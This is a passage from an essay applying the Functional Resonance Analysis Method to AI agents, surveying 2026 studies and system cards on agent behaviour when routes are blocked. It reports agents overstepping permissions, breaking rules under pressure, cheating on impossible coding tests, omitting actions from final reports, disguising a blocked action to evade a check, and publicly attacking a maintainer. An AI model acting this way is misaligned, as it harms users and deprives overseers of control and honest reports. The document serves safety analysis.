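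A gap of 38 percentage points is far too large to be chance with 100 runs per condition, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28 to 48 points. Rare behaviours are harder to measure. According to Fournier and colleagues, seeing a behaviour at least once with 95% confidence requires enough runs *n* that (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, where *p* is the probability that it occurs in a given run. That means 99 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. With ten runs per task, a common number in the studies above, an analyst would miss a 3% behaviour about three times out of four. The analyst might then see it for the first time in a blocked run and wrongly attribute it to the obstacle.

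### Why a change in behaviour is not enough

A confused agent also behaves differently when conditions change. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested how six small language models behave when a tool call fails and the harness adds the call and its error message to the prompt. Among the four possible next actions Gumaan compared, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, although the error message should have lowered it.

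This would appear in the decomposition as a large between-condition part, even though repeating the call does nothing for the task. Gumaan also replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that mentioned neither success nor failure, and found that 83% of the effect came from having the call in the prompt, which means the models were mostly copying text they had just written.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, but larger ones can also get stuck. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that when Gemini 3 Flash planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two benchmarks, often after the call had failed or returned nothing.

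Three further checks help to distinguish adjustment from confusion.

**The new route still serves the goal.** In the sales example, the analyst would count how many of the 41 runs that used the backup delivered the correct figure for this month. If 38 did, the agent was probably working around the obstacle. If only six did, confusion would be a better explanation. The analyst has to write down the goal before the runs, including any limits the user cares about, because almost any result serves some goal in hindsight. In the flight-delay study, the rule-breaking runs included the seven highest scores, but they did not do the task that the instructions described. Passing this check does not make a workaround acceptable, because a route can serve the goal and lack approval.

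**Different obstacles produce different routes to the same goal.** Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 400 tasks in which they could make a chosen tool fail in a fixed way, so every model faced the same faults. Some faults were temporary and disappeared if the agent tried again. Others were permanent, so the agent had to switch tools or, if no alternative existed, stop. When the prompt warned them about possible failures, nine models recovered from 81% of the temporary faults that produced an error message, but from only 38% of the permanent ones. An agent that always repeats its last call would pass the temporary cases and fail the permanent ones, so recovery from temporary faults is weak evidence of adjustment.

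Agents recovered even less often when the tool returned plausible but wrong data instead of an error, about 28% of the time for temporary faults and 18% for permanent ones. An agent is unlikely to adjust to an obstacle it hasn't detected, so the analyst should include some obstacles that don't produce an error. Including one that the developers did not plan for also helps, because otherwise the test may only detect a fallback rule written into the harness. The routes also have to match the obstacles to count as purposeful adjustment. The calculator agent in Moshkovich and colleagues' study took many routes with no obstacle, so the analyst should compare the mix of routes under each obstacle with the mix in normal runs.

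**The behaviour stops when the obstacle is removed.** Most agents start each session afresh, so a new session with a working password only repeats the baseline. A better test is to restore the password partway through a session that involves several figures, and let the agent see that the database works again. If the agent was adjusting, it should go back to the database for the next figure, unless it has a good reason not to, such as having already downloaded everything it needs. If it keeps using the backup, it may be copying its own earlier actions, as Gumaan's small models did. For an agent with memory between sessions, the analyst should also check the next session.

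An agent that passes all three checks has shown purposeful adjustment to the obstacles in the test, but it may handle others badly. Researchers who put agents under pressure, for example with deadlines, can use the same comparison if they also measure how the agents behave without the pressure.

### What "purposeful" has to mean

These checks cover only what the agent does, and some philosophers would say that behaviour alone is not enough to call a change purposeful. The behavioural side of the dispute goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A roulette wheel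 has no such final condition, but a torpedo that uses signals from its target to correct its course does, whether or not it knows what a ship is.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition is far too broad, since an observer can interpret almost any process as heading towards some end. He argued that purpose requires a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. A person can also search for something that doesn't exist, in which case the behaviour has no object to reach. In resilience engineering, David Woods raises a related doubt when he describes machines as literal-minded, since a machine may follow its model of a situation without detecting that the model no longer fits.

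The doubt about understanding matters in practice for agents. Suppose the database rejects a password because it has expired, or because a manager has deliberately withdrawn the agent's access. The error message might be the same either way. The agent can sensibly ask for a new password if an expired one is the only obstacle. But withdrawn access is an instruction to stop, so an agent that finds another way in has misunderstood the situation, however skilfully it reaches the figure.

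But an analyst can test for this misunderstanding without deciding whether the agent has beliefs. One set of runs could include a note that the password has expired, and another a note that the manager has withdrawn access. If the agent uses the backup equally often in both, it is not responding to the difference between an expired password and withdrawn access. Analysts can test many other questions about understanding by adding conditions in the same way.

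FRAM needs the behavioural definition because an analyst can observe what an agent does in its runs and how its outputs vary, while there is no agreed way to observe a desire or belief in a language model. Taylor's complaint about loose interpretation is fair, but the comparison with a baseline and the three checks answer much of it, because a roulette wheel would fail these tests. A thermostat might pass some of them in its one narrow task. That is acceptable for FRAM, since the analyst wants to know which conditions a function responds to and how.

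The objection about understanding is strongest for untested situations. A nurse who knows why a drug is urgent can often work out what to do when something new goes wrong, and colleagues can rely on that to some extent. An analyst who has only seen an agent cope with expired passwords and broken tools has much less reason to expect it to respond sensibly to a new kind of obstacle.

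## What agents do when the prescribed route is blocked

An agent that meets an obstacle can try again, find another permitted route, report that it is stuck, or do something nobody authorised. In 2026, researchers and AI companies measured how often agents act without authorisation, mostly in simulated workplaces. The results range from 0% to 87% of runs, largely because the agents' situations differed. Some met an ordinary error with no instructions for handling it. Others had a rule that left no permitted way to finish the task, or had lost the rule from their context.

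### Ordinary errors

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a website, and simulated seven everyday faults, including a missing file, a missing software package, a web page that no longer existed and a site that refused repeated requests. Each task also had a version without the fault. The researchers looked for "accidental meltdowns", unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error. The 13 behaviours they list include searching unrelated files, getting round access controls, contacting strangers and reporting false results.

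Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the same method found only one. Agents took 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 with a fault and 0.41 without. The test for purposeful adjustment requires this kind of baseline comparison, and the gap is far too large to be random variation.

The comparison does not show that all these agents were adjusting purposefully. One agent was confused. It asked for a data file, received an ordinary web page, treated the page's code as the data, and reported meaningless statistics as findings. Another agent kept looking for a file after the website had refused its requests. It widened the search to other parts of the site and to outside services, came across the owner's CV, and used a simulated mail tool to send the owner an unsolicited request for the file. It was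 still pursuing the task, but it had gone well beyond what the user asked for.

Small steps of this kind can have large consequences. In a trial run, an agent tried to open a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website, then collected every text file in the researcher's public code. One was a well-known safety test containing requests about biological weapons. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually involved university administrators and campus security. An outcome so disproportionate to a missing file fits FRAM's principle of emergence.

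Jha and colleagues' 64.9% figure covers a wide range of behaviour. An agent can receive a medium rating for advising the user to loosen a file's permissions, or for searching broadly for another public copy of a missing file, which some users would call resourceful. The users in the experiment had not said what was off limits, so the language model that applied the ratings had to judge what an agent should have inferred. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the behaviour labels they checked, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown.

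For an analyst, it is more troubling that agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully. A user who reads only the final report therefore cannot reliably tell whether the agent took an unusual route.

More capable models did not generally behave better. Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although the samples for most models were small. In a pilot with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained a medium- or high-severity behaviour. The 40 runs in which the agent was set to keep working until it reached a stated goal produced 52 such behaviours, compared with 39 in the 40 normal runs. Opus 4.8 reported its actions more often than the other models did, but left out 32% of them.

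### When no permitted route is left

In the experiments on ordinary errors, the agents had no instructions about where to stop. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied agents whose goal conflicted with an explicit rule. In one scenario, a user has to be in Tokyo by 09:00, but the rules forbid air travel. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. If the user has not mentioned urgency, the agent explains that no permitted route exists and declines, but if the user stresses the urgency, it books a flight "as an exception".

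Jiang and Tang use the term agentic pressure for the tension that arises when an agent's workable options shrink while the consequences of failure grow. The term describes the agent's circumstances and doesn't imply that the model feels stressed. Sources of pressure include shortages of time or money, tools that keep failing, rules too rigid for the situation, and users who plead or insist. The experiment used 1,000 tasks adapted from three existing benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios, each in a low-pressure and a high-pressure version.

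Safety adherence is the average share of applicable rules that the agent respects at each step:

SAR = (1/T) Σₜ (1/Kₜ) Σₖ cₜₖ

Here *T* is the number of steps, *Kₜ* is the number of rules that apply at step *t*, and *cₜₖ* is 1 if the agent respects rule *k* at that step and 0 if it doesn't. If two rules apply at each of two steps, and the agent respects both at the first step but only one at the second, it scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Averaging over steps can hide a serious violation. If the only rule forbids flying and the agent books a flight at the last of 20 steps, it still scores 0.95.

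Goal success is the share of runs in which the agent achieves what the user wanted, even by breaking a rule. For tasks with no permitted solution, a well-explained refusal also counts as success.

| Model | Adherence, low pressure | Adherence, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 0.131 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.122 | 0.116 |
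| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.609 | 0.690 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety for success. GPT-4o fits this description best: its adherence fell by 0.166 while its goal success rose by 0.081. Llama-3-70B shows the same pattern much more weakly. The other three models scored lower on both measures, which could simply mean that they did worse on harder tasks. In a preliminary test with travel plans, longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to reduce the share of constraints that agents met. Goal success is also an awkward measure of a trade-off because it combines forbidden successes with proper refusals.

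The evidence about motive comes from the text the models wrote while working. GPT-4o scored this text from 0 for a principled refusal to 5 for an elaborate justification of breaking the rule. GPT-4o's own runs averaged 4.6, the highest of the five models, and Qwen3-8B's averaged 1.6. Three people also scored a sample of 300 runs, and GPT-4o matched their majority view 92.3% of the time. The scores therefore describe the text reasonably well, but the justification a model writes may not be what caused its action.

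Jiang and Tang also tried shielding the planner from pressure. In one call, the model reads the user's messages and the raw error logs, removes the signs of urgency and frustration, and writes a neutral summary. In a separate call, it plans the next step from that summary alone. This reduced the fall in adherence from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B the fall shrank from 0.130 to 0.047, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score under low pressure.

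The evidence that self-reflection makes matters worse is weak. When GPT-4o had to criticise its own plan before acting, its adherence fell by 0.180 instead of 0.166. The difference has no reported margin of error, and self-reflection slightly reduced the fall for Qwen3-32B. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the agents that companies use now.

### When the rule drops out of view

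*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about pressure. The Tencent researchers built a simulated environment, FORGE-Bench, and ran five models through 1,800 tasks in 16 areas of work, including email, refunds, databases and cloud computing. They count a run as a loss of control only if the agent takes an unauthorised action that changes something in the environment, so considering a forbidden action or attempting one that the system blocks doesn't count.

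In one task, an agent has to prepare to roll back a faulty software release and then wait for the release owner's approval. As the session grows, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that keeps the goal and the availability of a rollback but omits the need for approval. The agent then carries out the rollback without waiting, although it does wait when the summary includes the approval rule.

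The main experiment separately varied how urgent the task was, whether the agent's context still contained the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was available. Each combination of the last two factors had 300 runs.

| Limits in the agent's context | Forbidden action available | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

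The zeros are unsurprising, because an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. The important comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. In ten further areas of work, with high urgency, missing limits and a forbidden action available, the rate was 62%, ranging from 30% to 92% across models. Repeating those tasks with the limits restored and nothing else changed produced no loss of control in 250 runs, though with that many runs the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

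The researchers also tested whether compaction itself caused agents to lose control. On four of the tasks, agents never lost control when they had the full conversation or a summary that preserved the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, agents lost control in 87% of runs. The researchers chose these tasks for their high rates of lost control, so 87% is not typical, but the difference between the summaries is clear.

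Urgency had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate of overstepping from 14.5% to 17.7% across the main experiment, and from 49.3% to 60.7% where the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available. In that second case, one of the five models became slightly less likely to overstep.

Jiang and Tang found agents breaking rules that they had just acknowledged, while Ying and colleagues found agents mostly keeping to limits that they could still see. The results may differ because the agents had different options. In the Tokyo example, the agent could not arrive on time without breaking the rule. In FORGE-Bench, a permitted course of action was always available, so an agent could usually finish the task within the limits. The studies also used different models and measures. FORGE-Bench used 2026 models and counted only unauthorised effects, whereas Jiang and Tang averaged rule-keeping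 over every step.

FORGE-Bench's results support the explanation about options. The 9.3% figure represents 28 runs in which agents overstepped limits that were still in view. The published totals for each task imply that all 28 came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a missing research file. Ying and colleagues label the task's mechanism "path exhaustion", which suggests that the agent ran out of ordinary places to look. Agents overstepped in 28 of the 50 runs of that task in which the limits were visible and the forbidden action was available. Two models did so every time, and two never did. The only permitted option left may have been to report failure, which the benchmark counts as a safe outcome. Evidence from one task and five models is suggestive at best, but the task resembles the situation that Jiang and Tang studied.

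An analyst should treat the two cases differently. An agent that books the forbidden flight is adjusting to an obstacle by breaking a rule in its context. An agent that carries out the rollback has met no obstacle. It is taking the obvious next step under incomplete instructions, as a new employee might if a handover note left out the approval rule. In FRAM terms, the rollback function has lost part of its control aspect, and the variability comes from the upstream function that wrote the summary.

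### What developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model and what they found. These cover newer models than most academic studies do and sometimes include real use. But the companies choose the tests and which results to publish, so the cards are best for learning what kinds of behaviour occur and how a model compares with the previous one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes evaluations in which the intended solution was impossible. In the coding version, the agent could either say so or cheat, for example by writing a program that handled only the test cases. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of these tasks. When the instructions asked it to report an unreasonable task instead of cheating, the rate fell to 23%.

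Instructions worked less well when the agent operated ordinary programs through a screen. When an email it had to forward was missing, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When it had to label an item in a project that didn't exist, it created both. Anthropic calls this over-eagerness and found more of it than in earlier models, even when the instructions discouraged it. In FRAM terms, the invented email gives the next function an output that is on time and looks precise but is false.

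Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, calls actions "reckless" when they ignore common-sense or explicit safety limits in pursuit of a user's goal. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card's findings, explains that the company considered the model both its best aligned so far and its greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong and its methods are harder for people to follow. In one incident, after an automatic check blocked an action, an early version of the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get the same action through in disguise. A further check stopped it. Anthropic found that early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and found no clear cases in the final version.

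The card for the next generation, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If that reading is right, missing information cannot explain all such cases, and some are more like the forbidden flight than the premature rollback.

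OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Some of the evidence comes from what OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and let the new model respond instead. In one simulation, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. The agent was responding to a real obstacle, but the substitution did not serve the user's goal and so fails one of the checks for purposeful adjustment.

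Shortcuts also made GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model, hard to measure. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither estimate robust.

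Later results from OpenAI are better. The company tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's card for Astra also describes fewer destructive actions and fewer attempts to get round controls in realistic office settings. But the improvement was smaller in a broader test, where Astra still overstepped. Sify reports that across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

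### From test rates to real work

The high rates of overstepping in experiments are compatible with the low rates in everyday use, because experiments on blocked routes put an obstacle in every run, while most real tasks go smoothly. If one task in 1,000 met a certain kind of obstacle and the agent overstepped in half of those cases, it would overstep in 0.05% of all tasks. A company that looks at all its traffic would call this rare, but a team whose database password expires every month could see it often. For a FRAM model, the rate of overstepping when the obstacle is present is more useful than the overall average, as long as the analyst also knows how often the obstacle occurs.

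Public records of harm cannot provide either rate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases. In 261 of them, an AI system went beyond what the user had asked for or understood it could do, and in 91 of those 261 the system was mostly working on its own. The researchers warn that such counts reflect what people reported. Their definition of an agent is also broad enough to include chatbots and an image editor that changed a student's skin colour.

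The incidents show that this behaviour has consequences outside the laboratory. Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and had inherited an engineer's access rights. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. In another case, a maintainer rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The rejection had blocked the agent's route, but the post seems unlikely to have helped get the code accepted.

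Anthropic's review of real cybersecurity incidents found two recurring problems in its models: a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that they were working on the real internet. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than any similar ones in its earlier system cards. The misreading matters for interpreting experiments because an action that is harmless in a simulation can do harm if the agent mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

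### Recovery that helps

Most of these studies tested for bad behaviour, so they provide less evidence of how often an agent's improvisation is useful. The best figures come from Zhu and colleagues' experiment with failing tools, in which agents recovered from most temporary faults that produced an error message but from well under half of the permanent ones.

Anthropic tested a related ability in more than 100 realistic coding scenarios. In some, the user blamed a failure on a plausible but wrong cause, such as a delay in updating internet addresses when the real problem was a wrong database address in a settings file. An agent that accepted this explanation would wait and retry. Opus 4.6 was more likely than its predecessor to investigate for itself and find the actual cause. It was also better at noticing that a user's command would fail or destroy data, and at telling the user so. Users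 would normally welcome these departures from their literal requests. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, which is a reason to trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

Stopping can also be a good response. The agent that declines the trip to Tokyo gives the user a chance to change the deadline or lift the ban on flying. FORGE-Bench counts reporting a block or asking the operator for help as a safe outcome, and all 250 runs with the limits restored ended safely. The same kinds of agents that overstep in one situation can recover, ask or stop in another. Forbidding all workarounds would prevent some of the harm but also much of the useful investigation, so the latitude given to an agent has to balance the two.

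### Efficiency and thoroughness

In resilience engineering, the established explanation for why people take shortcuts is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which Hollnagel describes in *The ETTO Principle* (2009). Efficiency means reaching a goal with as little time and effort as possible, and thoroughness means checking beforehand that conditions are right and the action won't have unwanted side effects. People have limited time and resources, so they can't fully do both. They check less when the demand for results is high and work more slowly when safety is the main concern. Hollnagel does not regard this as a defect in people, because the same shortcuts usually get the work done. The intensive-care nurses in Furniss and colleagues' study made this trade-off when they checked high-risk drugs more thoroughly than low-risk ones.

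Some agent behaviour looks much the same. The agent that analysed a web page as if it were data skipped a check that would have taken seconds. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes reported that a program was finished because some of its tests had passed. The evidence is mixed on whether the released model does this more than Opus 4.5. In a sample of conversations that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misstated its progress more often than Opus 4.5 did. When the company replayed older conversations that had gone wrong, Opus 4.6 did so less often.

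The trade-off also appears between models. In the coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 read files more carefully and caught more hidden errors than Opus 4.5, but worked somewhat less efficiently. It occasionally spent a long time exploring a project when the task was only to correct three known values in a settings file. Much of the difference between the models came from training, whereas a nurse can move between careful and quick work during a shift as the risks change.

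Workarounds fit the theory less well. A shortcut saves effort, but in Jha and colleagues' experiment, agents that met an error took two to three times as many steps as usual, and the runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than those without. The agents searched very thoroughly for a way to finish but paid little attention to side effects, although Hollnagel counts such attention as part of thoroughness. They mainly gave up keeping within the limits of the task.

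This difference affects which remedies are likely to work. If people skip checks because they are short of time, giving them more time should help. But when Jha and colleagues allowed GPT-5 more reasoning effort, unsafe behaviour did not become less frequent. They also considered limiting the number of steps in a run, which would prevent some of the unsafe behaviour but leave many more tasks unfinished.

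It is also unclear whether urgency affects agents the way time pressure affects people. A nurse with several infusions running out has less time for each check. In most experiments with agents, urgency is a sentence in the prompt, and the agent has as many steps available as before. This may be one reason urgency had a modest effect in FORGE-Bench. Jiang and Tang's high-pressure tasks combined urgent language with rules that obstructed the goal, so their averages do not show the effect of each separately. However, the refusal in the calmer version of the Tokyo example suggests that the wording mattered there.

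The nurses' checks also varied with the stakes, but there is little evidence that agents' caution does. In FORGE-Bench's additional tasks, agents whose limits were missing rolled back a live system without approval in every run, permanently deleted records in 28% of runs, and granted someone privileged access in 20%. They may have been more careful with deletion because it is irreversible, but they revoked a security key in active use in 52% of runs, which is also irreversible in the benchmark. The tasks differed in many other ways, so these figures can't show whether agents' caution depends on the stakes. Testing that would require keeping the task and the obstacle the same and changing only how much harm a mistake would do.

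## Choosing a function type for an agent

When Carlucci and colleagues modelled a coding agent in FRAM, they had to override the default assumption that technology varies little. They describe the agent's output as varying with context, at high frequency and with large amplitude, much as a person's does. But the agent works at machine speed and scale, and without the "social accountability or situational awareness" that limits how far people's work varies. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human.

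David Slater, a safety researcher, starts from the definition of a function as something that has to be done, whoever does it. Hill and Slater (2024), in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, call functions "agent agnostic", where "agent" means any performer. Slater and Kunzler (2025), in *Using FRAM to Model and Improve AI-Human Interactions in Legal Contract Checking*, apply the same idea to language models and advise analysts to treat people and AI equally, as "dynamic functions". On this reading, FRAM needs no extension to cover language models, because any performer's output can vary.

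Both sides agree that agents vary, but it is still unclear whether an analyst learns anything from knowing the performer that a good description of the function would leave out.

### People, software and agents compared

In the first row of the table, the entries for people and conventional software are Hollnagel's defaults.

| | People | Conventional software | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency and amplitude of variation | High frequency, large amplitude | No significant variation while conditions match the design | Often high frequency and large amplitude, depending on the model and task |
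| Response to obstacles | Adjust, ask or stop | Follows a programmed response or reports an error | Retries, finds another route, asks, stops or oversteps |
| Fatigue | Yes | No | No, but instructions can drop out of a long session |
| Accountability | Answer to colleagues, employers and the law | None of its own | None of its own |
| Memory between tasks | Yes | Whatever the designers chose to store | Usually none unless developers add it |
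| Same errors in every copy | No copies, though shared training can produce shared mistakes | Yes, a bug is in every copy | Yes, including errors of judgement that no programmer wrote |
| Sudden change on replacement | Usually one person at a time | Yes, mostly in features the developers meant to change | Yes, in every function that uses the model, and often in ways nobody specified |

If an agent loses an instruction when the harness compacts its session, a fresh session with the full instructions would help. Rest would not, even though the lapse may look like that of a tired colleague who forgets an instruction.

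Accountability affects how people work before anything goes wrong. A clerk who may have to explain a payment has a reason to ask about an odd one. Nobody can hold an agent to account like this, so responsibility stays with the organisation that uses it. Slater and Kunzler point out that clients pay law firms to check contracts partly because the firms are heavily insured and clients have recourse if a firm makes a mistake. A law firm that uses an agent still owes its clients that assurance, so the FRAM model needs a function in which a person answers for the result.

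Speed matters because errors can accumulate before anyone notices them. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice format and someone spots the mistakes two hours later. By then, a clerk who handles 12 invoices an hour could have processed up to 24 incorrectly, while a set of agents handling 600 an hour could have processed up to 1,200 incorrectly.

### Why shared errors and model replacement matter most

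In the coffee example of functional resonance, the crooked filter and the early water had separate causes, so they rarely occurred together. If copies of one model perform several functions, the same weakness can affect all of those functions at once.

Suppose one agent reads the amount on each invoice and a second agent checks it, and a wrong amount gets through if both misread the same invoice. If each misreads a share *p* of invoices, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

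P(both misread) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If *p* is 5% and the agents' errors are independent, both misread 0.25% of invoices, or 25 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, both misread about 263 in 10,000. If they always err together, both misread 500, and the check catches no errors. Each agent's error rate is 5% in all three cases, so an analyst who looked at each function separately would not see the difference.

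Carlucci and colleagues raise this concern about an AI that reviews another AI's code, and about the model that monitors the agent. The monitor may share the agent's blind spots, which adjusting its alert thresholds can't fix. They suggest this possibility but did not measure it. Mehta's repeated-run experiment gives it some support. The most consistent model made most of its errors on questions where its actions hardly varied from run to run, so a second copy would probably have repeated many of those errors.

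Replacing the model can suddenly change all of these functions. Carlucci and colleagues call this "model swap discontinuity" and worry that a company may start using a new model while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. This can cause trouble even when the new model is better. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reviewer who had learned where Sol went wrong might check the wrong things in Astra's work.

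None of FRAM's three function types covers both an agent's variation from run to run and the variation shared by functions that use the same model. Conventional software also has shared variation, because every copy has the same bugs and an update changes them all. But analysts using FRAM assume by default that the output of technological functions hardly varies, so they have little reason to look for shared variation. The human type allows for plenty of variation, but its typical sources, such as fatigue and cognitive style, mostly differ from one person to the next. The organisational type fits model replacement quite well, because replacing a model, like changing a staffing policy, is a rare change with large effects. It does not fit an agent that takes a different route on every run.

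A more basic problem is that a type describes one function, so it cannot represent a shared error, which is a relation between functions. An analyst can already represent that relation in FRAM by adding a background function, "to supply the model", and entering its output as a resource of every function that uses the model. Slater is therefore right that the notation needs no extension. However, the three existing defaults would not prompt an analyst to add this function, which supports Carlucci and colleagues' case for changing the guidance.

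### Keeping an existing label

The simplest option is to classify the agent as technological and override the default assumption that such functions are stable. This label is accurate, works in the existing software, and doesn't suggest that the agent is accountable for anything. This option works well if the agent's output varies but the agent has little freedom in how it produces that output. It is not enough for an agent that improvises, because the override corrects only the expected amount of variation. A colleague who reuses the model later may also miss the override, see "technological", and assume the usual stability.

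The human label gives a better first guess about how much an agent's output varies. It also makes the analyst more likely to ask how the agent copes with obstacles. But most of the typical sources of human variability don't apply to an agent, and neither do some of the remedies. Shorter shifts won't help, and a warning from a manager has no lasting effect unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions.

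More seriously, the human label can lead analysts to assume safeguards that come with people. For instance, a clerk who has heard that a supplier is in a legal dispute may hold back a payment, but an agent can take the dispute into account only if the information reaches its context. Analysts may also assume that a second agent provides a reasonably independent check, as a second clerk would.

### Adding a fourth type

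Hollnagel keeps the three types mainly because they are practical, so adding a fourth would not conflict with any deep principle. Carlucci and colleagues don't specify what their extension should contain. To match the existing types, a fourth type would need a default frequency and amplitude of variability, and a list of its typical sources.

Earlier work already lists most of the sources of variability in an agent's performance. The internal sources are the limits of the model's ability, random sampling, possible conflicts between its training objectives and security goals, and a tendency to be helpful at the expense of caution. The external sources are the quality of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sandbox settings, the user's description of the task, and the code the agent reads as context. Analysts can use this checklist whichever function type they choose.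 I would add the last two rows of the table, because an agent's tendency to err matters more when other functions share it.

A default frequency and amplitude would be much harder to justify. Unlike people, language models get new releases every few months. Mustahsan and colleagues found a much larger random share in GPT-4o's results than in GPT-5's, so a default based on one model could soon be out of date. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, and they warn that other analysts might build a different FRAM model from the same material. Their study shows that the technological default is wrong for at least some agents, but it is a weak basis for setting a new default.

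### Splitting the agent's work

An agent's work usually includes steps that ordinary software performs the same way each time, such as checking permissions or running a command. An analyst can model these steps as technological functions and keep the agent's choice of action as a separate, improvising function. *Blogs & Papers*, a page on FRAM's official website, describes an experimental feature of the Visualiser that would help by grouping several "child" functions under one "parent". In its example of a Formula 1 pit stop, the parent "Remove Tyre" contains lifting the car, positioning the wrench, engaging the wheel nut and loosening it. The analyst can view the parent for an overview and open it for the details.

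Modelling the agent and the software that runs its tools as separate functions shows where the variation arises. Carlucci and colleagues chose a simpler model that combines the two in one function. Another of their functions combines automated tests with human code review, although they note that these vary in different ways. Combining them kept the model small, but the diagram doesn't show which part of each function is stable.

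A split is useful only if the agent cannot bypass the stable steps. If a script validates payments but the agent can also pay through a web browser, a separate "validate payment" function makes the system look safer than it is. Even after a split, the improvising part still needs a label or a description.

### Dropping types

The remaining option is to ignore who performs a function and describe how its output varies. This approach has a good deal of support among people who develop FRAM. *What is an Ontology for FRAM, and Why Does It Matter?* proposes functions, variability, couplings, resonance and emergence as the method's core concepts, but not function type. According to Hill and Slater, early versions of the Visualiser had the three types built in, but development moved towards metadata, which lets users attach any data to a function. An analyst could use metadata to record an agent's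 model version, error rate and permitted tools.

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) offers a precedent. The researchers modelled a car overtaking a slower one on a rural road, once with a human driver and once with a highly automated system. They described the variability of each separately, then compared how it spread. For the human driver, they interviewed drivers and observed 30 people in a simulator. For the automation, they relied on interviews with experts, so half of the comparison rests on informed opinion about what the system would do. An analyst with access to an agent can improve on this by running the agent repeatedly.

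Grabbe and colleagues also warn against the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without side effects on the rest of the system. An analyst using performer-neutral functions could make this mistake by replacing a clerk with an agent and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The people who receive the agent's output may check it less than they checked the clerk's, or check for the wrong errors.

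Slater's own work shows how hard it is to leave the performer out. Slater and Kunzler give functions names such as "AI First-Pass Review" and "Human Filter AI Suggestions". They list model updates, prompt design and changes in the data as sources of variability for AI, and fatigue, time pressure, expertise and trust for people. These lists serve much the same purpose as function types. Slater's *The Turing Analogy in FRAM* (2025) contrasts human adaptability with machine precision. An agent blurs this contrast because it improvises and is sometimes imprecise.

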